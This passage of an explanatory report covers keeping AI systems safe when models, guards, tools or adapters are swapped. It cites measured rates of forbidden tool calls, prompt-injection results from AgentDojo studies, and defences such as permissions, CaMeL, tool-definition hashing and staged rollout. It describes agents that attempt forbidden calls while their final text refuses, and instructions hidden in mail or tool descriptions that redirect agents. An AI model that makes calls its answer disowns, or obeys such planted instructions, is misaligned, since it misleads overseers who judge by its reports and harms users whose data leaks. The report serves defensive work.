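| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

The reminder helps every model, but the gain ranges from 15 to 42 points. A company that relied on it with GPT-5.2 and then switched to DeepSeek V3.2 would go from 73% to 38% with the same prompt. Gupta and colleagues also found that a safety reminder reduced divergence in all five models they tested, from 25% to 3% in Gemma-3-27B but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B.

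Encouraging tool use made five models less safe but appeared to make DeepSeek safer. DeepSeek's average fell from 3.4 to 1.8 calls per run, and runs without any calls always count as safe. Claude's lead in safety has a similar explanation: under the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. A low rate of forbidden calls may therefore result from using tools less often, and a new model or prompt that makes the assistant more useful could remove that protection.

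The final text does not reliably show what the model did. When encouraged to use tools, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 79% of the runs that ended in a written refusal. With the safety reminder, the share ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek. A guard that checks only the final answer would pass these runs as refusals.

### Why a refusal may not stop a tool call

The models seem to detect harmful requests both in chat and when they have tools. Rodríguez and colleagues found a direction in the internal state that separates harmful from harmless requests in chat, and it still separated them when the model had tools, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. But the models refused a tool request only at a much higher harmfulness score than a chat request. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern after harmless fine-tuning.

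Restoring the internal refusal signal is only a partial repair. When Gupta and colleagues reset it to its level in chat, 13% to 34% of unsafe calls became safe in four of their five models, and 90% did in the fifth, Gemma. Most of these improvements occurred because the model made no call at all, and at least 80% of the calls that models still made were unsafe. In Mistral and Llama, raising the signal further, enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls, also removed 87% to 90% of the harmless ones.

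### Instructions hidden in retrieved content

A mail assistant has to read messages from strangers. A message may contain instructions meant for the assistant, and the model receives them in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request. Researchers call planting such instructions indirect prompt injection.

*AgentDojo*, a test environment from 2024, measures how well agents withstand prompt injection. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing mail or booking a trip, and 629 security tests. NIST, the US standards institute, lists four simulated settings: a workspace, travel, the chat service Slack and banking. In each security test, an agent working on a legitimate task comes across data with instructions for a different, malicious one. Testers can measure both the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes.

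Swapping the language model can considerably change how often prompt injection attacks succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models in a public competition, and finds that model family and training mattered more than general capability.

The location of the hidden text also matters. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models through AgentDojo with identical text in either a tool's output or its description. The safety ranking of the two models reversed between these locations in 35 of the 78 pairs. For example, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini-3-Flash would lower the average attack success rate from 54.9% to 8.8% for tool outputs but raise it from 6.8% to 74.6% for descriptions. An owner who tested the new model only on tool outputs,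 such as inbox messages, would conclude that the swap improved safety.

Sakib and colleagues also tested three defences on the banking tasks: repeating the user's request, putting markers around untrusted text, and using a filter to withhold some tools from the model. The table gives averages over three models.

| Defence | Success rate, tool output | Success rate, tool description | Ordinary tasks completed |
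|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeated request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

The two defences that work through the prompt do not protect against text in a tool's description. The filter stops both kinds of hidden instruction, but with it the agents complete fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. The completion rates are consistent with a sample of only 48 runs, so the apparent gains from the first two defences could be noise, but the drop in completed tasks with the filter is too large to be noise. Because the figures are averages, they don't show how much each defence's effect varies between the three models.

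Developers can also train a model to give the user's instructions priority over text from other sources. Replacing the model removes that defence, so the owner has to rely on whatever training the new model received.

### One guard with different models

The same guard model can have different benefits and drawbacks when the language model changes. *SafeHarbor* (2026) tested one guard with three models.

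| Model | Harmful requests refused, without and with the guard | Harmless requests refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.3%, then 84.9% | 2.8%, then 5.6% | 69.4%, then 68.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.1%, then 84.1% | 18.7%, then 14.8% | 59.7%, then 62.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.8%, then 94.3% | 1.1%, then 17.6% | 82.1%, then 65.7% |

The guard raises Claude's refusal rate by 4 points and Qwen's by 53.5 points. On harmless tasks, it does not lower Claude's score but lowers Qwen's by 16.4 points.

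Suppose the mail company replaces Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Qwen3-32B and keeps the guard. Refusals of harmful requests rise from 84.1% to 94.3%, but most of the system's protection now comes from the guard. If the company later switches to a weaker guard, the refusal rate could fall towards 40.8%, whereas with Claude it would have stayed at about 80%. Two swaps that each look acceptable when tested separately can therefore do more damage together.

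A guard can also become less useful when the model changes. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, a guard against hidden instructions, with the newer model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Without a defence, the standard attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. The guard lowered that to zero, but it cut the share of completed tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%, and attacks that adapted to the guard still succeeded 8.2% of the time. The owner of a more resistant model may prefer a lighter guard, or none for low-risk tasks.

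### Rules enforced outside the model

Prompts, training and guard models all depend on how a model responds to text. A permission, by contrast, is a rule that ordinary software checks before executing a call. The mail company might let the assistant write to colleagues freely but require a person to confirm any message to an outside address. The software checks the recipient field in the same way whichever model filled it in.

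Cartagena and Teixeira ran their six models with and without such rules, which blocked forbidden calls and removed private data from tool outputs. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often either way, although the test could have missed a difference of less than 10 to 13 points. With the rules, however, all six models had fewer runs in which they attempted a forbidden call and then revealed private data in the answer. The drop was 6 points for Claude and 31 for GLM. The rules therefore protected data without a detected change in the models' behaviour, as an owner would want from rules that must keep working after a model swap.

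The rules didn't stop every leak. GLM revealed private data in 57% of all runs, which were split equally between no rules, silent monitoring and enforcement. If silent monitoring made no difference, GLM still leaked data in roughly a third of the runs with enforcement. The data presumably reached the model through calls that the rules permitted or in forms that they didn't detect.

How much a rule interferes with legitimate work also depends on the model. On legitimate requests, DeepSeek triggered the check for forbidden calls in 14.2% of its runs and Claude in none. DeepSeek sometimes requested more data than it needed, such as a complete configuration file after it had already found the relevant setting. A company that switched to DeepSeek would keep its protection, but the same rules would interrupt ordinary work more often.

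A stricter approach separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. CaMeL, a 2025 design, does this with two language models and an interpreter. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Anna the agenda from Tom's last message.

1. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find Tom's last message, extract the agenda, send it to Anna.
2. The second model reads the message and extracts the agenda. It has no tools.
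3. The interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks the company's policy before it sends anything.

Tom's message can affect the text of the agenda but can't add a step or change the recipient. The interpreter and the policy provide this protection, so the company can replace either model without losing it. A weaker first model would write worse programs and complete fewer tasks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, also from 2025, describes a simpler version in which the agent commits to its plan before it reads any untrusted text.

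Some useful requests don't fit this separation. If the user writes "do what Tom asks in his message", the steps depend on the untrusted text, and the company has to refuse the request, ask for confirmation or loosen the rule. The separation also doesn't ensure that the agenda is true.

A policy also has to suit the task. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes an agent that has to follow a policy for each task. No attack on it succeeded in the AgentDojo tests, but those tests used ideal policies, supplied in advance. The result is good evidence that software can enforce a correct policy. It doesn't show how often a company would write one that is too loose or blocks legitimate work.

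External rules depend on the tools even if they don't depend on the model. Suppose the rule about outside addresses checks the "to" field, and a new version of the send tool adds a field for blind copies. The assistant can now blind-copy people outside the company without confirmation, although neither the rule nor the model has changed. Rejecting any field that the rule doesn't mention would prevent this, but blind copies would fail until someone updated the rule.

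Such rules can also fail if a tool does more than its definition says. A tool that is described as only reading mail might also mark messages as read or forward them to another service. Separating trusted from untrusted data likewise depends on correct labels. If a calendar tool starts including text from outside invitations, the company can no longer treat all of the tool's output as trusted.

### Tools whose definitions change after approval

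Many assistants get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The assistant's software requests a list of tools from the program that provides them, called a server. Each entry has a name, a description and a specification of the tool's arguments, and the software usually passes all three to the model. The server can change the list later and notify the software.

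An employee may therefore approve a mail tool on Monday and, on Friday, use a tool with the same name but a different definition. Most such changes are improvements or corrections. The danger is that the software may apply the old approval to the new definition. The prompt-based defences that Sakib and colleagues tested gave no protection in that situation.

One remedy is to pin the approved version. The software computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the definition:

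h = H(name, description, arguments)

A company can pin a tool's definition by recomputing its fingerprint at each connection and suspending the tool if the fingerprint has changed. In practice, any change to the definition's text produces a different fingerprint. If the tool's server runs on the company's own computers, the company can pin the server's code as well. With a remote server, the fingerprint covers only the definition, and the operator can change the code behind it without any visible sign. Pinning also delays useful corrections, including security fixes.

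A digital signature shows that a tool definition came from the holder of the publisher's key and that nobody altered it on the way. A publisher can still sign a careless update, so updates with valid signatures also need review.

Renewed approval puts the decision back with a person. It works best if the software shows the old and new definitions side by side and asks only when something relevant has changed. People who have to approve several harmless edits a day will probably stop reading them.

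The fingerprint detects the change, the signature identifies its source, and a person judges its content. None of these remedies measures how the language model responds to the new description. Because models respond so differently, a definition that worked safely with the old model may need to be tested again with the new one.

### Safe parts and an unsafe combination

Even an accurate check of each part can miss a danger that arises only when the parts work together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that checking the parts separately can't, in general, guarantee that the combined system is safe.

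The proof treats a system as a set of capabilities with rules for how some lead to others. A rule S → T means a system with all the capabilities in S also gains those in T. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), contains A and everything gained by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

The smallest case has three capabilities. In the mail assistant, let u₁ be reading private mail, u₂ sending mail to outside addresses, and f the forbidden one, sending private mail out of the company. The only rule is {u₁, u₂} → {f}. Then

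cl({u₁}) = {u₁}
cl({u₂}) = {u₂}
cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

The two capabilities are safe separately but unsafe together. This failure can occur only if some rule has at least two conditions. If every rule had only one, the combined system could reach only what one of its parts could already reach, so combining safe parts would always be safe.

A single counterexample rules out a universal guarantee but does not show how often real swaps fail. Spera also examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use and found that 42.6% contained joint dependencies, in which one capability needs several others together. Such dependencies also occur in harmless tasks such as booking a trip, so this figure is not a failure rate.

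The definition of safety is also strict. Under it, the mail assistant is unsafe because it could send private mail outside, even if it never does. The company needs the assistant to both read and send mail, so it can't remove either capability. It can instead block the dangerous combination with a permission, which in this model means deleting the rule that leads to f.

Despite the theorem, an owner can still check the whole system after each swap by updating the list of capabilities and rules and computing the closure again. With n capabilities, m rules and at most k conditions per rule, the computation time grows only in proportion to n + mk. But the list is hard to make complete. If nobody records that the new send tool accepts blind copies, the calculation will miss that route.

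Another theorem in the same paper is wrong. It states that a capability adds less to the closure as the starting set grows, but in the smallest case, adding u₂ to an empty set adds one capability, while adding it to {u₁} adds two, u₂ and f. The paper's performance guarantee for choosing capabilities one at a time depends on this theorem, so owners should not rely on that guarantee.

In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (November 2026), Franco and Gershenson proved that no list of certified agents can include both agents of every safe pair without also including both agents of some unsafe pair. A stricter list could exclude every unsafe pair, but it would also exclude some safe ones.

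## Checking a swap before release

Approving components one at a time doesn't show that they are safe together, so an owner who swaps one has to check the combination that will run. In ordinary software, a rule from systems engineering can sometimes establish, without a test, whether the combination is safe. The rule rarely works for neural networks, so the owner has to test the whole pipeline and release it gradually.

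### The replacement rule

Engineers can describe a component with a contract, which lists what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. Contracts are a practical way to write assumptions about a system's environment into its specification, according to Gleirscher and Kugele's *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of methods for designing safety-critical systems.

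A replacement is acceptable if it assumes no more and guarantees no less than the part it replaces. Let A be the set of situations in which the old part has to work, and G the set of things it may do in them. With A′ and G′ for the new part, the rule is

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G

where the second condition only has to hold in the situations in A. If the other parts relied on nothing beyond the old contract, they will work with the new part too, and nobody has to retest them. The mail tool that gains a field for blind copies breaks the second condition, because it can do something the old one couldn't.

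The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 also has a simple contract. It accepts up to 77 tokens and returns 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. A new encoder that accepts only 50 tokens assumes more about its input, and one that returns vectors of 1,024 numbers breaks the guarantee about its output. Software can check both conditions, but matching dimensions don't ensure that the backbone can use the vectors.

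Concept erasure needs a much stronger guarantee, for instance that no prompt asking for nudity makes this backbone generate it. Nobody can define that set of prompts exactly or test all of them. The guarantee also depends on the backbone, not just the encoder.

An engineer might try to limit how far the embeddings can move:

‖E′(p) − E(p)‖ ≤ ε for every prompt p

One possible check is to require the new encoder's embeddings to stay within a distance ε of the old encoder's. If a change of size ε in the embeddings never changed the picture by more than Lε, the new pictures would stay close to the old ones. But L has to cover the worst case over all denoising steps, and Ziv and Sharif measured average sensitivity over images with random disturbances. A useful upgrade would probably fail this check anyway, because a better encoder is supposed to produce different embeddings.

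The owner can measure a statistical guarantee, such as an unsafe rate of at most 2% on 1,000 fixed prompts. But that figure describes the whole pipeline, and it no longer applies once any part changes. Safety engineers faced this problem before neural networks became common. Gleirscher and Kugele describe a mobile robot that could kill someone without any component failing, because it lacks a function to stop early for moving obstacles. In their survey, they found little research on how to divide a system's safety into separate requirements for its parts.

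### A staged upgrade

Software companies often release a new version in stages and watch for problems before everyone gets it. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) adapt this practice to systems that stay in use while their AI components change. They test this on a simulated robot arm with separate modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects. They enter each new version in a registry as a candidate, and the old version keeps control until the candidate passes its checks.

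A compatibility check asks four questions about the candidate.

- Interface: can the rest of the system still call the module?
- Policy: do the existing rules cover everything the new version can do?
- Behaviour: do its success rate, running time, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries stay within the expected limits?
- Recovery: can the system still stop the module and return to the old version?

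A candidate with an interface failure is rejected immediately. One with a behaviour failure can only be tested further, and one with weak recovery can go live only with a rollback ready.

The paper's grasping-module example shows why a policy check isn't enough. The new version grips 40% harder and skips an optional alignment check. It succeeds more often, and every grasp stays within the permitted force. But anomalies rise from 5% to 18%, and the rollback procedure had relied on the alignment check.

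A candidate that passes goes through five more stages. The last column applies them to the mail assistant.

| Stage | Robot arm | New language model in the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The candidate does set tasks with added noise, delays and tool failures | The model handles stored requests with simulated mail |
| Shadow deployment | The candidate gets the same live inputs as the old version but controls nothing | The model proposes tool calls, which the software records and doesn't execute |
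| Gated activation | The candidate takes control if its results meet the limits for that setting | The model serves a small share of users |
| Monitoring | The system tracks performance, rule violations and anomalies | Staff track refusals, blocked calls and complaints |
| Rollback | The old version takes over again | The old model returns with its own adapters and monitor threshold |

The limits depend on where the system runs. The same candidate might be unrestricted in simulation, restricted on a real robot, and prohibited near people.

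Shadow deployment is harder for systems that act than for systems that only answer. Two versions can't control the same robot arm at once, so the new one runs in a parallel simulator. With a mail assistant, once the new model chooses a different tool call from the old one, the real results no longer match its call, and a simulated tool has to supply results instead. Rollback is also limited, because restoring the old model doesn't recall messages the new one has already sent.

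### What the robot experiments found

Qin and colleagues made 42 candidates, 18 with harmless improvements and 24 with planted faults. The compatibility check accepted all the harmless ones and blocked 18 of the faulty ones. The six it missed had small faults. One kind raised the anomaly rate by 0.04, below the limit of 0.05.

The sandbox caught 60% of the regressions found before activation, and shadow deployment caught the other 40%. Unstable retries appeared only in shadow deployment, where the candidates ran under live timing.

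The main experiment compared three strategies in 15 runs of six upgrade rounds each. The table gives the results for the final round.

| Measure | Keep the old modules | Install every upgrade | Staged upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

Staged upgrades gained 1.9 points over the old modules, about a quarter of the 7.4 points gained by installing every upgrade. The success rates also varied so much between runs that chance could explain the differences. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that staged upgrades keep most of the benefit of upgrading.

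The safety result is clearer, because the difference in unsafe activations is far too large to be due to chance. There were no unsafe activations in the 15 final rounds, but the true rate could still be as high as 18%.

Strict limits can also block good upgrades. In a test with three sets of limits, the pipeline stopped every faulty candidate but had an error rate of 54% to 64%. The paper's label for these errors, "false acceptances", can't be right if no faulty candidate got through. The errors were probably harmless upgrades that the pipeline rejected.

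Qin and colleagues disturbed the arm after an upgrade, for instance with sensor noise or delays, and rollback succeeded in about 80% of attempts. An owner should therefore test rollback before relying on it.

The paper also estimates what each stage contributes. Unsafe activations rise from 0% to 6.2% without shadow deployment, to 10.4% without monitoring and to 12.5% without the sandbox. With only the static interface and policy checks, the figure is 16.7%. However, Qin and colleagues derived these intermediate variants from logged data and did not run them as separate experiments. They switched off a stage in the decision rules and recalculated the outcomes, which can't show how removing one stage would change what happens in another. (The paper mentions a re-run of two variants that agreed to within two points, but it also lists re-runs of both as future work.)

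The planted faults matched the four questions in the compatibility check, so the check would probably miss a larger share of faults that arise by accident. The whole study also took place in simulation. It is reasonable evidence that later stages catch faults that earlier ones miss, but its percentages don't apply to a language model or an image generator.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a new model gives no unsafe answer to 300 test prompts. If its true unsafe rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

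p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If 300 test prompts produce no unsafe answers, the upper 95% confidence limit on the unsafe rate is about 1%. A service that handles a million similar requests could still produce 10,000 unsafe answers. The limit after n prompts without a failure is about 3/n, so an owner who wants a limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

This calculation assumes the judge detects every unsafe answer. If it detects only half, the limit after 300 prompts is about 2%. The prompts also have to resemble real use and be independent, so ten rewordings each of 30 requests provide less evidence than 300 different requests.

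Comparing two versions takes more prompts. To detect a change in the unsafe rate from p₁ to p₂, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (80% power). Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% requires 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts per version.

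| Rise in the unsafe rate | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | About 2,300 |
| 15% to 18% | About 2,400 |
| 1% to 5% | About 280 |
| 1% to 10% | About 100 |

Large failures take little testing to find. A few dozen prompts would reveal a drop in refusals as large as the one Cao and colleagues' Alpaca adapters caused in Llama-3.1-8B.

Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, the new version fails on every prompt that the old version failed on, and about 800 prompts are enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. The reduction is smaller if the two versions fail on different prompts.

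A test can find no significant rise in the failure rate even when the rate has risen, so the owner should check the range of differences consistent with the results. If both versions fail on 1% of 2,300 prompts, the true difference could be about 0.6 percentage points in either direction. The new version passes if the owner will accept a rise of up to one point, but the test is too small to rule out a rise of more than half a point.

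Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, even if nothing has changed. Repeating a failed comparison on new prompts is better than ignoring it or rejecting the component straight away.

### Twenty adapters and 1,350 combinations

Suppose a company offers 20 LoRA adapters and lets users load up to three at a time. There are 20 single adapters, 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three:

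20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350

Testing each combination on 300 prompts takes 405,000 answers, and testing each on 2,300 takes more than three million. Letting users change the strength of each adapter adds more cases.

The number of combinations to retest depends on which part changes. Replacing one adapter affects 191 combinations, namely the adapter alone, 19 pairs and 171 sets of three. Replacing the backbone affects all 1,350.

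The company can reduce the work by restricting what users may load. If it permits only the 20 single adapters and 30 popular combinations, it has 50 cases to test.

A team that wants to keep allowing any three of the 20 adapters to be combined can test 67 sets of three that together include all 190 pairs. This should reveal most failures that occur only when two particular adapters are combined, unless the third adapter hides the problem. It could easily miss a failure that needs three particular adapters, because 1,073 sets of three remain untested.

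### A sensible order

Since large failures take few prompts to find, the owner can run small tests first and save the larger ones for candidates that pass.

1. Check the files. Software compares dimensions, fingerprints and declared base versions, and confirms that every safety measure still loads. For adapters, the check includes the size of the weight change, as in the audit of public adapters.
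2. Run about 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts through the complete pipeline. This is enough to reveal a collapse in refusals or a guard that blocks nearly everything.
3. Reset the settings that tend to drift, above all the thresholds of activation monitors.
4. Compare the old and new pipelines on a few thousand prompts, with a margin fixed in advance. The most serious harms come first.
5. Test the adapter combinations that users can load, starting with the most popular.
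6. Begin shadow deployment, then give the new version to a small share of users.

Resetting thresholds before the large comparison ensures that it covers the configuration the owner will release. If the owner repairs something after that comparison, the candidate should go back to the second step, because the repair is also a change.

Some failures are too rare to find before release. If one request in 10,000 leads to harm and the new version doubles that rate, detecting the change takes about 235,000 requests per version. Few test sets are that large, but a busy service may receive that many requests in a day. Monitoring can find the problem, but only after some users have encountered it.

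### Versions, signatures and inventories

Such tests are useful only if the owner knows which version is running. A developer may offer a hosted model under a general name, which can later point to new weights, and under a dated name for one fixed version. If the owner uses the general name, the developer can swap the model without the owner doing anything, while a dated version stays in place until the owner chooses another or the developer retires it.

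Once a provider retires a hosted model version, the pipeline's owner can't roll back to it, so the retirement date is the deadline for testing the successor. Owners of downloaded models avoid this problem if they keep a copy of the weights.

A version number is weak evidence of compatibility. Qin and colleagues cite research on software libraries in which about a third of releases introduced breaking changes despite their version labels. Even a small update to a neural component can change a monitor's scores while leaving the interface unchanged, so a "minor update" label doesn't justify skipping a test.

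For an adapter, the owner should record the base model's name and exact version. A fingerprint of the base weights identifies the model more reliably than the adapter's model card, which can be wrong.

Publishers can sign a weights file, just as they can sign a tool definition, but a valid signature is no evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests.

A component inventory brings these records together. It should list each part's version, source and fingerprint, along with the safety measures that depend on that part. For example, the entry for an activation probe would name the backbone, the layer, the threshold and the stored prompts used to set the threshold. Anyone planning to replace the backbone can then see that the threshold needs retesting.

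A developer's safety report for a release helps an owner choose a component, but it covers the developer's configuration and can't cover a customer's adapters, system prompt or tools. A hosting company is in a better position because it can apply the same output filter to every community variant it runs, as Replicate does with its safety checker.

### Who answers for a modified model in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must document the model and inform the companies that build on it. Someone who modifies the model may become the provider of the modified version.

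The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when this happens. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the main test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a modification meets this test if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission calls such cases exceptional and expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold.

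If a modifier does not know how much computation the original model took and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models.

A small adapter can fall far below the threshold and still change safety. Cao and colleagues trained each of their adapters on 1,600 examples. Suppose an example has 250 tokens on average, which makes 400,000 tokens in total. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter and token, so for a model with 8 billion parameters the total is

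6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁵) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶ operations

A third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²², more than a million times as much. Yet some of these adapters removed a large share of the model's refusals.

The Commission uses computation as its measure because a very large amount of extra training will probably change a model significantly. But a little training can also change a particular behaviour a great deal. One could argue that an adapter that removes refusals from a highly capable model significantly changes the model's systemic risk, and so meets the main test despite using little computation. However, the FAQ describes the exception only in terms of computation, so the publisher of a small adapter has little reason to expect a provider's duties.

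The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. In a later FAQ, the Commission's AI Office also considers how much control the modifier has over the resulting system, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, but the AI Office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies.

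Crossing the threshold wouldn't necessarily require a new safety test. The European Commission's guidelines limit the modifier's duties to the modification, mainly documenting the changes and the new training data. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier, as its new provider, also has to assess and reduce the risks of the modified version. When the original provider updates its own model, the result counts as the same model, and the provider has to keep the documentation up to date.

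Owners who use open models may receive less information. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from giving documentation to the companies that build on them, unless the model has systemic risk.

A company below the threshold can still be responsible, as the provider of an AI system, for the product it builds. The rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in regulated products, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Systems already in service by then will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

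A component swap could therefore bring an older system under the high-risk rules. It is unclear how large the change would have to be. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that in June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modifications and on how suppliers share responsibility.

Two other rules apply to image generators regardless of how much computation a modification uses. Since 2 December 2026, providers have had to mark generated content in a machine-readable way, with some exceptions. Mayer Brown explains that, from the same date, they may not put a system on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images of identifiable people. Replacing a decoder can remove a watermark, and moving to a newer pipeline can remove a safety checker. Neither swap involves training, but either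 could leave the provider without a measure it needs to comply.
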